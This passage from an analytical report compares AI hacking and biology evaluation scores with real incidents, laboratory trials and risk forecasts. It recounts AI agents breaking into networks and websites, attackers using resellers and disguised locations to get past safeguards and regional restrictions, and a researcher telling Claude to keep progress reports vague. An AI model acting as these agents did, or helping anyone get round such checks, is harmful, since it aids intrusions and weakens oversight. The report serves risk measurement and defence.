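| A cheap open-weight model breaks into websites | 16 September 2026 | From 25 September 2026 | Test 9 days earlier |

The first row is evidence against waiting for a model to finish a range before worrying. Anyone who did so would have been about seven months late, because the people behind GTG-1002 could step in where Claude got stuck.

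Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs has confirmed the July attack. According to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, AI agents mapped 21 connected government systems, took over more than 85 accounts and stole more than 2,564 personnel records in about four days. It's doubtful that Mythos Preview's score gave defenders three months' notice of the attack, although it seems to have predicted it. Access to that model was restricted, and AISI's estimate implied that open-weight models would match it between August and November. If the attackers used an open-weight model, it was probably weaker than Mythos Preview.

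The dates are also rough. ThreatDown, a security company, describes a shift "from assistance to orchestration in four months", counting from Anthropic's August 2025 report to its November one. But Anthropic had identified the first operation in June and the second in mid-September, about three months apart. In *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*, Morris places the credential theft that a criminal's agents completed in under six hours in the second quarter of 2026, although Google's account of it came out in September. Because reports can appear several months after an attack, an apparent gap of three months between a test and an attack could easily be one month or five.

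Testers and attackers can download an open-weight model on the same day, so whether the test results or the attack come first is partly chance. The nine days before the Cairn campaign therefore probably don't measure warning time. A test of an open-weight model gives real warning only if the testers get the model before its release.

### Stage of attack

In Google DeepMind's experiment in early 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best at staying hidden and second best at developing malware. Among the accounts that Anthropic banned over roughly the following year, the most common use of Claude was also staying hidden, followed by developing malware.

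Some of this agreement comes from how MITRE ATT&CK divides up attackers' work. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* counts 457 entries in the catalogue for avoiding detection and 66 for moving through a network, so an account is much more likely to match at least one entry in the first group. The bans also record what attackers asked for, which may not have worked.

The one clear mismatch is in information gathering. Gemini 2.0 Flash did badly on those challenges, yet Google found that research was still among attackers' most common uses of AI in 2026. Looking up a published flaw is easier than the challenges were, so a low score on them may be a poor measure of how well a model does the research attackers mostly want.

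Some prominent tests cover a stage that many attackers skip. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares the Chinese model Kimi K3 with others using ExploitBench, which gives a model a flaw and measures whether it can develop a complete exploit. But most of the intrusions in the GTG-50014 extortion cases started with stolen credentials, and someone with a valid password doesn't need an exploit to get in. Anthropic argues that AI's effect on the whole sequence of an attack is a bigger danger than its ability to develop exploits at scale.

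Only 6.5 percent of the accounts Anthropic banned up to March 2026 had used Claude to move through a network. Models have since become far better at this on ranges. If attackers want that ability and safeguards don't block it, the share should be clearly higher in the next set of bans, which Anthropic could check. If it stays at 6.5 percent, ranges are probably measuring something that attackers either can't get Claude to do or prefer to do themselves.

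### Attacker skill

The RAND trial implied that 2025 chatbots might help novices with easy attacks but would rarely get them through hard ones. Its April 2026 rerun with agents implied that people with little training could soon break into many unpatched systems. We would therefore expect some crude attacks by novices in 2025 and more serious ones from spring 2026.

A few cases fit. *AI Hacking Incidents* lists a novice who built malware in March 2025. It also links teenagers with AI-made programs to two attacks early that year, on the Japanese companies Rakuten Mobile and Kaikatsu Frontier. It grades the AI use as confirmed in the malware case but only suspected in the two attacks. In spring 2026, the lone hacktivist GTG-50029 got into at least 14 organisations.

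Nobody knows what these people could have done without AI, though. The hacktivist had a custom scanner for exposed API keys and a tool for rotating between them. Either an experienced programmer or Claude could have written both, and the finished tools would look the same.

Attackers' mistakes may be better evidence of their own skill than their tools are. The French-speaking criminal in GTG-50014 ran automated password searches that suggest a capable engineer, but also left a server address and several access tokens exposed. One would expect that combination if AI supplied part of the skill, but it isn't proof, because experts also make careless mistakes.

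In Talos's prompt logs, by contrast, experts got much more out of AI than novices did, which the RAND trial did not predict. Anthropic concludes from its banned accounts that orchestration, rather than technical skill, now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones. This test remains undecided, and more cases of the same kind won't settle it. Investigators would need to know attackers' histories, for instance from court cases that reveal the defendant's training and earlier attempts.

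### Novelty

Tests such as ExploitGym and Zero Energy reward models for finding new ways to break into systems, but most reported attacks use known methods. Verizon found few unusual techniques in Anthropic's data, and Anthropic writes that none of the 2026 operations it reported depended on an entirely novel one.

These findings are about techniques, and attackers can exploit a new flaw with a known technique. MITRE ATT&CK lists breaking in through a public-facing server as one technique, whether the flaw is ten years old or the attacker has just found it. Verizon's calculation therefore can't detect what exploit tests measure. The same Anthropic collection includes new flaws in WordPress and in a security product.

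Paubox, which sells email services to healthcare organisations, takes Verizon's finding to mean that existing controls are still the right ones but defenders have less time to apply them. That advice is reasonable for stolen passwords but helps less with a flaw that has no patch yet.

One new flaw in popular software can also lead to more victims than many ordinary campaigns do. Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached 11 Organizations in 26 Seconds*, reports that AI agents compromised 395 organisations through flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing printers. Hackread, which published Waqas's report, calls the flaws zero-days in a headline. If people found the flaws and AI agents exploited them, the case is stronger evidence of the agents' speed and scale than of their ability to find new flaws.

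In an invented example, 98 campaigns use old methods and hit 5 organisations each, while two use new flaws and hit 400 each. The new flaws account for 2 percent of campaigns but 62 percent of victims (800 of 1,290). Exploit scores could therefore still be relevant to harm even if few attacks were novel. A low share of novel attacks would mean that the scores are a poor guide to what a typical attacker does, which is to try the easiest method first.

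### Model

Counting attacks per model ranks them in nearly the opposite order from the one the scores suggest. The attackers in Unit 42's campaign used only GLM and DeepSeek models, while Mythos Preview appears in no reported attack. But attackers choose models for reasons other than skill, and the models in that campaign never refused a request. Check Point Research (2026) reproduces a table in which one user recommends AI assistants that nobody restricts or monitors.

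A fair comparison would hold access constant and vary the score, or hold the score constant and vary access. Two models may now make the second comparison possible. K-News' *DeepSeek почти сравнялась с секретной моделью OpenAI в тестах на кибервзлом* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model scored only slightly below Daybreak, an OpenAI hacking model with restricted access, in a test by the evaluation company Vals. If attacks with the DeepSeek model turn out to be common and attacks with Daybreak rare, access must explain most of the difference, since the models' scores are almost the same.

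The first version is harder because it would need several open-weight models with different scores on one benchmark, and a record of how often attackers tried each model and succeeded against similar targets. NIST's comparison on ExploitBench provides suitable scores, with margins of error for each model. The exposed Cairn panels come closest to a suitable attack record, but most of them belonged to one operator.

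### What can distort the comparison

Any two things that rise over the same years will correlate. AISI's best apprentice-level scores were about 9, 10 and 50 percent in late 2023, early 2024 and late 2025. The ledger has 5, 27 and 80 incidents for 2023, 2024 and 2025. The correlation between the scores and the incident counts is 0.96, but the correlation between the calendar year and the incident counts is 0.97, so the scores predict incidents no better than the year does.

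Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, reports that experts attribute the autumn's attacks to the new models. The experts may well be right, but cheaper models, free attack tools and better detection all arrived in the same period. The case would be more convincing if attacks jumped suddenly soon after a sudden jump in scores, especially if attacks that AI can't help with stayed flat.

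Safeguards can hide a real relationship between test scores and harm. Developers restrict their strongest models most tightly, so the models with the highest scores appear in the fewest intrusion reports. The GTG-50020 group's failed attempts to reach an unreleased Claude model are good evidence that attackers are interested in such models.

Attackers may also get more out of a model than testers do. Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes a single operator who ran a system of 12 AI agents against organisations in 11 countries. Other attackers can download ready-made scaffolding. Anthropic found several groups using public frameworks such as PentAGI, and Miessler links seven of the 154 tools in his database to confirmed breaches. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing models in isolation "materially understates the risk", because the danger comes from the model, its tools and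 its autonomy together. Booz Allen has a reason to stress the danger, since it wants the United States to speed up its own work on AI hacking. But AISI's gain of nearly 10 percentage points from two weeks of scaffolding work supports its argument.

Test scores can also overstate what an attacker could do. AISI switches off safeguards and allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt on a cyber range, but an attacker with a few stolen API keys may be unable to get around the safeguards or use that many tokens. A model's score can therefore be too low for a skilled group and too high for a beginner.

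Defenders also react to the scores, which makes them harder to compare with real intrusions. Suppose a new model would raise attackers' success rate from 5 to 10 percent, but a warning based on its score persuades enough companies to patch their systems that the rate stays at 5. Someone comparing the score with the outcome would conclude that the warning was false, even though it had prevented the increase.

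### Success rates on different scales

A few rates from tests and attacks look similar enough to invite comparison:

| Source | What counts as success | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, Mythos Preview on The Last Ones | Taking over the whole network | 10 attempts on one network | 30% |
| GTG-50029, the hacktivist | Internal access to an organisation | 42 targets | At least 33% |
| Card theft in September 2026 | Compromising an organisation | More than 100 attacks | Up to 27% |
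| Cairn campaign | Breaking into a company's website | More than 1,200 websites | About 8% |
| Enclave, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Running code on the target | 11 vulnerable targets | 100% |

*AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes one operator whose agents compromised 27 organisations and stole more than 600,000 card records.

The hacktivist's 33 percent and Mythos Preview's 30 percent are close by coincidence. In AISI's test, Mythos Preview started inside an undefended network and had to take over all of it. The hacktivist had to get past each organisation's defences, but succeeded on gaining access to one internal system. AISI tested the model repeatedly on one network, so its rate measures how reliable the model is. The hacktivist's rate comes from a single campaign against many organisations and depends heavily on how many of them had a weakness. Because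 AISI made only ten attempts, its result is compatible with a true rate from about 11 to 60 percent.

Siddik similarly argues that the tests have no common scale, because their tasks, scaffolding and definitions of success differ, and that none of them estimates the probability of a real incident.

The two rates for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash show what a conversion would require. If the Cairn operator relied on this model throughout, it succeeded against 100 percent of vulnerable targets in a test and about 8 percent of targets in the world. A simple formula can reconcile them:

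**real success rate = share of targets with a usable weakness × chance of exploiting it**

The campaign's 8 percent success rate could mean that 8 percent of the shops had a weakness the model could use and that it exploited every one, as it did in Enclave's test. It could also mean that a quarter of the shops had one and the model exploited about a third of those. The success rate alone doesn't show which is true, and Enclave's score doesn't help, because Enclave chose how many of its targets were vulnerable.

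That share also depends on the model. When Enclave reviewed the 11 successes, it found that six followed the planned route and five used routes its staff hadn't expected. A better model could raise the real success rate by finding weaknesses in sites where the owners and earlier models would have found none. A benchmark on which the older model already had full marks wouldn't show this improvement.

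### What missing reports can show

One well-documented intrusion is enough to refute the claim that a model can't do something. A lack of reports is much weaker evidence that it can't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50 percent chance that a model could enable some type of attack. If it could, suppose there is a 20 percent chance that within a year somebody does it, investigators notice, and they identify the model. If nothing is reported that year, the probability that the model has the ability becomes:

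**(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.44**

A year with no known case lowers the estimate from 50 to 44 percent, whereas a single solid case would raise it almost to 100. If safeguards cut the 20 percent to 2, a year with no known case lowers the estimate only to 49 percent. Mythos Preview's clean record is about equally weak evidence. Anthropic held the records of its own tests and still missed a fourth incident on its first review, which shows how much can go unnoticed.

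A documented intrusion refutes only a specific claim. GTG-1002 showed that Claude could do most of the work in a real intrusion with people supervising it, but not that it could have done the same alone, or how often such attacks succeed.

### Adoption and impact

In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Kamilė Lukošiūtė and Adam Swanda of Cisco argue that even a perfectly accurate score would leave out most of what determines harm. Attackers first have to adopt a model, which is more likely if it cuts their costs, lets them attack many targets at once, needs little expertise, or helps them get past defences. The impact then depends on who the attackers are, whether AI makes new kinds of attack possible, and whether it brings in people who couldn't attack before.

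Lukošiūtė and Swanda tested this approach on chatbots that answer attackers' technical questions. They wrote 100 questions based on MITRE ATT&CK, phrased neutrally, as an attacker might. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 90 to 99 percent of them, and 33 to 55 percent of the answers were correct. They rated the risk as moderate, though these figures alone might seem alarming. In their view, the chatbots saved attackers some time but didn't let them attack on a much larger scale, and were of limited use to people without technical knowledge.

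Phishing is Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example of a capability that failed to predict harm. Experiments had shown that models write effective phishing emails, but the FBI recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. An industry group saw a sudden drop that year, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free web domains. If so, attackers may have been short of domains rather than well-written emails. Lukošiūtė and Swanda concede that slow adoption could also explain the figures. Verizon later found that phishing's share of breaches barely changed, which makes slow adoption a somewhat less likely explanation, though that finding has its own problems.

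Their framework is hard to check because "moderate" isn't a number, but it lists developments that would raise the risk: much more accurate open-weight models without safety training, and freely available tools that automate the later stages of an attack. Much of this had happened by autumn 2026. The Cairn campaign also meets most of their conditions for adoption, since it was cheap and the agents could work on many targets at once. These facts explain the campaign's size better than Enclave's 11 out of 11 does, though not its impact, which is still unknown.

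Lukošiūtė and Swanda recommend publishing costs alongside scores. They cite an estimate that AI costs about one-thirtieth as much as human labour on tasks both can do. The published costs of runs on AISI's ranges make it easier to judge whether an attack would be profitable.

### Scores as an early warning

Lukošiūtė and Swanda themselves discuss the best reply to this argument, which is that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities attackers will adopt. One that looks impractical today may become practical when prices fall. Broad testing at least shows which attacks have become possible. Lukošiūtė and Swanda answer that researchers still have to set priorities. That is true, but testing many capabilities with little effort and studying a few closely would serve both aims.

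Incident data also arrive late, sometimes after several stronger models have come into use. Defenders need earlier warning because organisations are slow to fix even the flaws that attackers already exploit. A test that gives a few months' notice can be useful even if it doesn't predict how many attacks will follow.

Frequent false alarms would undermine this case. Lukošiūtė and Swanda point to research on adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool image-recognition systems. More than 7,700 publications on the subject cite one founding paper, yet when Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote in 2025, there were no documented cases of criminals using the main technique to cause harm in working systems. Hacking scores have a better record, because attacks by AI agents did follow.

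The warning's usefulness depends on which result triggers it. Models first solved AISI's expert-level tasks around April 2025, so an alarm tied to that result would have come about five months before GTG-1002. An alarm tied to a model finishing a range would have come seven months after GTG-1002.

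## Biology and the worst cyberattacks: estimates without outcomes

Researchers can compare a hacking score with later attacks. For biology, they have tests, laboratory trials and forecasts, but nobody has publicly reported a biological attack in which AI helped cause mass casualties. Developers still use the resulting estimates to decide how tightly to restrict a model.

### Question-and-answer tests

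Many biological tests of AI models are sets of questions with known answers. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, Epoch AI, 2025) reviewed the tests of eight AI companies and found three benchmarks in common use. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the non-profit SecureBio, tests whether models can troubleshoot laboratory experiments. LAB-Bench covers general research skills, such as interpreting figures, and WMDP contains textbook-style questions about hazardous biology and chemistry.

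Virologists with internet access averaged only 22 percent on VCT questions in their own specialities. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of the virologists, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models.

It's unclear what such a score means for how much a model could help a beginner in a laboratory. In one part of LAB-Bench, for example, models must find errors that the test's makers inserted into published protocols, but a real attacker could just look up the correct protocol. Ho and Berg conclude that a low score is reassuring but a high score is ambiguous. They point out that the tests barely cover two of the sceptics' main objections, that laboratory work requires physical skill and that an attacker needs a well-equipped laboratory.

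Companies also run their own tests, and outsiders often can't interpret the results. In one test of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic compared plans for acquiring a bioweapon written by people with AI and by people with only the internet. It set the threshold for significant additional risk at five times the internet-only group's score. That group scored 25 percent, so the threshold would be 125 percent, and Anthropic didn't say whether a score could exceed 100.

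Ho and Berg didn't find strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make bioweapons. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4, because the tests could no longer rule out that possibility.

The benchmarks have since become less useful for comparing models. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many of the tasks are no longer informative. Recent gains came mostly on the difficult tasks, which are in theory the most relevant to real risks.

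### The Active Site trial

A more direct approach is to test what beginners can do in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the largest such trial, which the non-profit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

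Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks represented steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence, although the virus they produced was a kind that doctors use in gene therapy. They received goals but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged their samples didn't know who had used AI.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference far too small to show whether AI helped or hindered.

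With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At the actual rates, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A rough calculation gives a range of minus 10 to plus 7 percentage points for the difference between the groups, so the trial makes a large benefit from these models unlikely but can't rule out a smaller one.

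There were signs of a smaller benefit from AI. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In cell culture, 69 percent of them succeeded, compared with 55 percent of those without it, and they succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues estimate that, across all the tasks combined, AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

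Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. This fits the view that the real obstacle is a lack of tacit knowledge, the know-how people pick up by watching and practising. But an analysis of the participants' chats and notebooks suggests that bad advice was also an obstacle.

In the DNA task, participants had to choose the right fragments before assembling them. The original records suggested that 56 people with AI had chosen correctly, but only 12 of them succeeded, so the hands-on work looked like the main difficulty. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that many of the 56 had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right fragments and the right method. The hands-on success rate could therefore be as high as 41 percent (12 of 29) instead of 21 percent (12 of 56).

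The models had often given wrong advice about this step, and the analysis found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. The trial may therefore understate how much current models would help. But nobody has shown that they would help more, since some of the people who chose the wrong fragments might have failed at the lab work even with the right ones.

SecureBio's scientists also doubt that inexperience offers much protection. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this view limited support. More than half of the beginners without AI grew cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult, but very few completed the whole sequence.

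### From test results to expected deaths

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), written for GovAI, tries to estimate how many people might die, which the work described above does not do. Righetti also co-wrote GovAI's forecast about computer worms and was a senior author of the Active Site trial.

The estimate covers one scenario, in which up to five people, acting without a state or terrorist organisation, release a virus and cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. It multiplies six inputs:

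**expected deaths per year = number of people with the means × chance they could make the virus × chance they overcome practical obstacles × chance they try in a given year × chance of an epidemic × deaths in an epidemic**

Righetti rates the evidence for each one:

| Input | Evidence | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| People with the education and money | High | US statistics, scaled up to the world |
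| Making the virus in a laboratory | Low | Surveys and earlier expert estimates |
| Overcoming practical obstacles | Medium | Success rates of terrorist plots and other crimes; surveys |
| Trying in a given year | Low | Past terrorism, comparisons with other violence; surveys |
| Causing an epidemic | Low | Judgement about how released viruses would spread |
| Deaths in an epidemic | High | Natural pandemics |

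Expert judgement therefore matters most for three inputs: whether people could make the virus, whether they would try, and whether it would spread. A laboratory trial can measure only the first.

Righetti then imagines that AI passes two tests. In a trial, it enables an additional 10 percent of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics to make an influenza virus. It also helps such people write attack plans that a panel of security experts finds satisfactory. In this scenario, the estimated probability of an epidemic caused by such an attack rises from 0.15 percent a year to about 1 percent. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000, with a 90 percent range of about 1,000 to 305,000.

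The test result accounts for only part of this increase. It implies that the share of science graduates who could make the virus rises from 1 percent to 11 percent, which alone would make attacks by graduates 11 times as likely. Righetti also assumes that the share of capable graduates who would try doubles, presumably because making the virus would be easier, so attacks become 22 times as likely.

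Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate was 8,000 deaths a year, not far from Righetti's 14,000. Since they were reviewing Righetti's model, their estimate isn't independent confirmation, and they and Righetti could all be wrong if they all lack evidence about the same input.

### How well experts predicted the trial

The Active Site trial allowed a rare check on this kind of judgement. Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict how many participants would complete the core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compare the predictions with the outcome:

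| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

Most forecasters overestimated both the beginners and the AI. The virologists, who knew most about the work, were furthest off, but there were only 17 of them and the differences between groups could be due to chance. This is a reason to be wary of experts' estimates of who could make a virus. It doesn't show that their estimates are always too high, and forecasters have tended to underestimate how fast benchmark scores rise.

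The same people also estimated the probability that humans would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Among the 65 who answered both before and after seeing the trial's results, the median fell from 0.3 percent to 0.2 percent. That change is small compared with the disagreement among forecasters. In the first survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 percent or more.

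### Biological attacks before AI

The history of biological attacks offers another way to estimate the risk, but there are few cases. In 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh put salmonella in restaurant salad bars in Oregon, hoping to keep people from voting in a local election. The attack made 751 people ill but killed no one. In the early 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried and failed to cause harm with botulinum toxin and anthrax. It then turned to sarin, a nerve agent, and released it on the Tokyo subway in 1995. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. The FBI's suspect was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher.

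A base rate is how often something has happened in the past, and here it depends on which events are counted. All three cases count as serious attempts, but two made people ill, only one was fatal, and none started an epidemic. Over the 43 years since 1984, the base rate therefore ranges from one event every 14 years to zero.

These attackers also had little in common with the lone novice in Righetti's scenario. Aum Shinrikyo was a wealthy organisation that spent an estimated $60 million on weapons of mass destruction, and Ivins was an expert. Aum's failure shows that money isn't enough, but it happened more than 30 years ago, when biological techniques were harder to use and chatbots didn't exist.

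Public records also miss attempts. Righetti counts about eight public cases involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years. Some experts Righetti interviewed believe the true number of attempts is more than ten a year, which would be over 30 times as many. Even successful attacks can go unrecognised for a while. After the attack in Oregon, health officials at first blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers.

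Because the historical record is so sparse, Righetti also looked at other kinds of violence. Past terrorist cases suggest that about 0.01 per million science graduates would try to cause an epidemic each year. The rate of publicly known plots to kill the US president suggests about 0.1 per million, if epidemic terrorism is about as rare. Righetti chose 0.03 per million, with a 90 percent range from 0.003 to 0.3. The top of that range is 100 times the bottom, and better tests of AI models would not narrow it.

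### What zero attacks can show

It's tempting to treat the absence of attacks since the arrival of chatbots as evidence that the danger is small. It is evidence, but very weak. From the start of 2023 to early December 2026 is about 3.9 years. If attacks occur independently at a steady average rate, the probability of seeing none is:

**probability of no attacks = e^(−rate × years)**

Suppose that one expert expects an AI-enabled biological attack every ten years, a rate of 0.1 a year, while another expects one every thousand years, a rate of 0.001:

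| True rate | Probability of no attacks in 3.9 years | Probability of exactly one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 a year | 68% | 26% |
| 0.001 a year | 99.6% | 0.4% |

The two experts' estimates of the attack rate differ by a factor of 100, but zero attacks is the most likely outcome under both. The chance of zero attacks is 99.6 percent at the second expert's lower rate and 68 percent at the first expert's rate, so seeing none favours the lower rate by only about 1.5 to 1. Someone who initially found the two rates equally believable should now be about 60 percent confident in the lower one. It would take about 30 years without an attack to favour the lower rate by 20 to 1.

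A single attack would be much more informative, favouring the higher rate by almost 70 to 1. So the record could refute the optimists quickly, but confirming their view would take much longer.

Going 3.9 years without an attack is evidence against very high rates. If attacks happened once a year on average, the chance of seeing none in that time would be only 2 percent. But the same record barely helps distinguish between Righetti's estimates of 0.15 and 1.05 percent a year, because the chance of seeing no epidemic would be 99.4 percent at the lower rate and 96 percent at the higher. It would take around 250 years without an epidemic for the evidence to favour the lower estimate by 10 to 1.

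Assuming a steady rate also makes the 3.9 years look more informative than they are, because the models available for most of that time were much weaker than today's. If a model that could really help an attacker had been available for only six months, those six months without an attack would favour the rate of 0.001 over 0.1 by 1.05 to 1.

### Anthropic's biological cases

Anthropic's September 2026 report includes five biological cases and is the closest thing to a public record of biological misuse. Anthropic believes it is the first company to publish evidence of this kind. The report leaves out the names of the institutions and countries.

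| Case | What the users wanted from Claude | What Anthropic found |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | Help with a grant application for research that could make the virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Safeguards blocked the request; the platform the researchers used later sent such requests to other models |
| Bird flu | Weeks of help with planning and data analysis for research on how the virus adapts to mammals | Safeguards confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help |
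| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | A complete grant application | Claude Opus 5 drafted it in about an hour |
| Venoms | A catalogue of venom toxins and a system for designing new molecules | The stated goal was new medicines, but some designs could cause paralysis |
| Toxins | Computer redesign of several toxins for a national research programme | The researcher told Claude to keep descriptions vague in progress reports |

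All five cases involve dual-use research, which can serve both medicine and weapons. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic says it does "not assert that they intended harm". It sees the cases as evidence of significant dual-use research by people linked to states it is concerned about, but not of an imminent biological threat aided by Claude. These people got around its regional restrictions, often knowing that the work could be dangerous.

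In these cases, researchers wanted the models enough to go through resellers and disguise their locations, and in at least one case they got substantial help. But Anthropic doesn't report that anyone made a weapon, released a pathogen or fell ill. In the cyber cases, its logs could show Claude breaking into a network and copying the data. In the biological cases, the logs contain plans, analyses and grant applications, while any experiments take place in a laboratory that Anthropic can't see. It could only infer from later documents that the chikungunya work had gone beyond a funding proposal.

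Nobody can calculate a rate from the five cases either, because Anthropic chose which ones to publish. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. That figure is more useful than the five cases because it covers a fixed period, but it counts research projects, and nobody knows what share of such projects leads to a weapon.

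The people in these cases also differ from those most biological tests consider. The Active Site trial studied novices, and much of Righetti's scenario focuses on them too, whereas Anthropic's users were trained scientists, some with state support. AI may help them mainly by saving time, which none of the benchmarks measures. METR notes that trials with teams of experts would be much harder to run, because such teams are difficult to recruit and success is difficult to define in research that nobody has done before.

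### Can laboratory trials stand in for attacks?

If society can't wait for attacks, it has to rely on other evidence. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks the kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest: theoretical arguments, tests of models on their own, laboratory trials with people, and real incidents and near misses.

SecureBio adds that even a real attack might not settle the question. It expects the first attackers to be people who could almost have done it without AI, rather than complete novices, so investigators would struggle to prove that AI made the difference. The investigations of Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters took years even without that problem. Nobody knows what the lone hacktivist could have done without AI either, but researchers can compare many hacking cases, which they couldn't do after a single biological attack.

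SecureBio defends benchmarks mainly on the grounds that a developer can run them on every new model, while a trial takes months. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, and METR counted four frontier models released during it. METR therefore suggests running trials about twice a year and using them to check the benchmarks. SecureBio has a similar idea, which it calls "correlates of uplift". If researchers can find the benchmark questions that predict how much a model helps people in a trial, they can use those questions to estimate how much the next model would help.

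The name comes from vaccine research, where scientists use antibody levels and other immune measurements to estimate how well a vaccine protects people. They can later check those measurements against who falls ill. Biosecurity researchers can check a benchmark against a trial, but they have no attacks to check the trial against.

A trial could also overestimate or underestimate the risk from real attackers. Active Site gave its participants a working laboratory and all the materials, which real attackers would have to obtain without anyone noticing. It also split the work into separate tasks, some of them simpler than what an attacker would have to do. But an attacker might work for longer than eight weeks, be more determined than a paid volunteer, and get better at using AI. Of the participants with AI, 40 percent never uploaded a picture for it to examine.

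The forecasters treated trial results as relevant but far from decisive. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25 percent of people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5 percent of people without it. The median estimate of the risk of a large outbreak rose from 0.3 to 0.7 percent, so a hypothetical fivefold difference in laboratory success only about doubled the estimated risk.

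Because the inputs are multiplied together, a trial can more easily show that the risk is low than measure how high it is. If hardly anyone could make a virus even with the best models and plenty of practice, the risk from novices would be low whatever the other inputs were. If many people could, the risk would still depend on how many would try, and Righetti can't narrow that number to less than a 100-fold range. Showing that the risk is low would take a bigger trial than Active Site's, and the result would apply only to the models used in the trial. SecureBio also warns that wrongly concluding a model is safe would be far worse than a false alarm.

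Some of the other inputs can be checked without an attack. Researchers can test whether companies that sell DNA notice suspicious orders, and Righetti suggests that governments may have private information about foiled plots. The estimates therefore rest partly on evidence, but nobody can check the final figure, which policymakers care about most.

### The worst cyberattacks

Researchers can check estimates of ordinary AI-enabled cyberattacks against frequent real intrusions. The record of those intrusions includes stolen data, extortion and espionage, but nothing like NotPetya, the 2017 worm that caused about $10 billion in damage. For the worst attacks, cyber researchers, like biologists, have no outcomes to check their estimates against.

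The missing attacks could account for much of the expected harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI enables 1,000 ordinary intrusions a year that cost $500,000 each, or $500 million in total. Suppose it also creates a 5 percent chance each year of a single attack that costs $10 billion, which adds another $500 million a year on average. There would be an 82 percent chance that no such attack would occur in 3.9 years, so an estimate based only on recorded attacks would probably miss half of the expected harm, however good the records were.

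Ordinary intrusions can't fill this gap, because they provide little evidence about who would want to cause such damage. Most of the recorded attackers wanted money, data or secrets. A worm that destroys computers indiscriminately is a poor way to get any of these, and it may hit the attacker's own country. An increase in data theft therefore doesn't necessarily mean that anyone is more willing to release a destructive worm. A campaign against 1,200 online shops also doesn't show how far malware would spread once nobody was controlling it.

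Even so, cyber researchers are in a better position than biologists. They can study past worms such as WannaCry and NotPetya, whereas no terrorist has ever caused an epidemic. They can also see some of the necessary skills in ordinary crime, because the kind of exploit that could power a worm is also valuable to a thief. If criminals of middling skill started using AI to develop such exploits, investigators could find the exploits in theft cases. That would confirm the capability assumption in GovAI's worm forecast before anyone released a worm.
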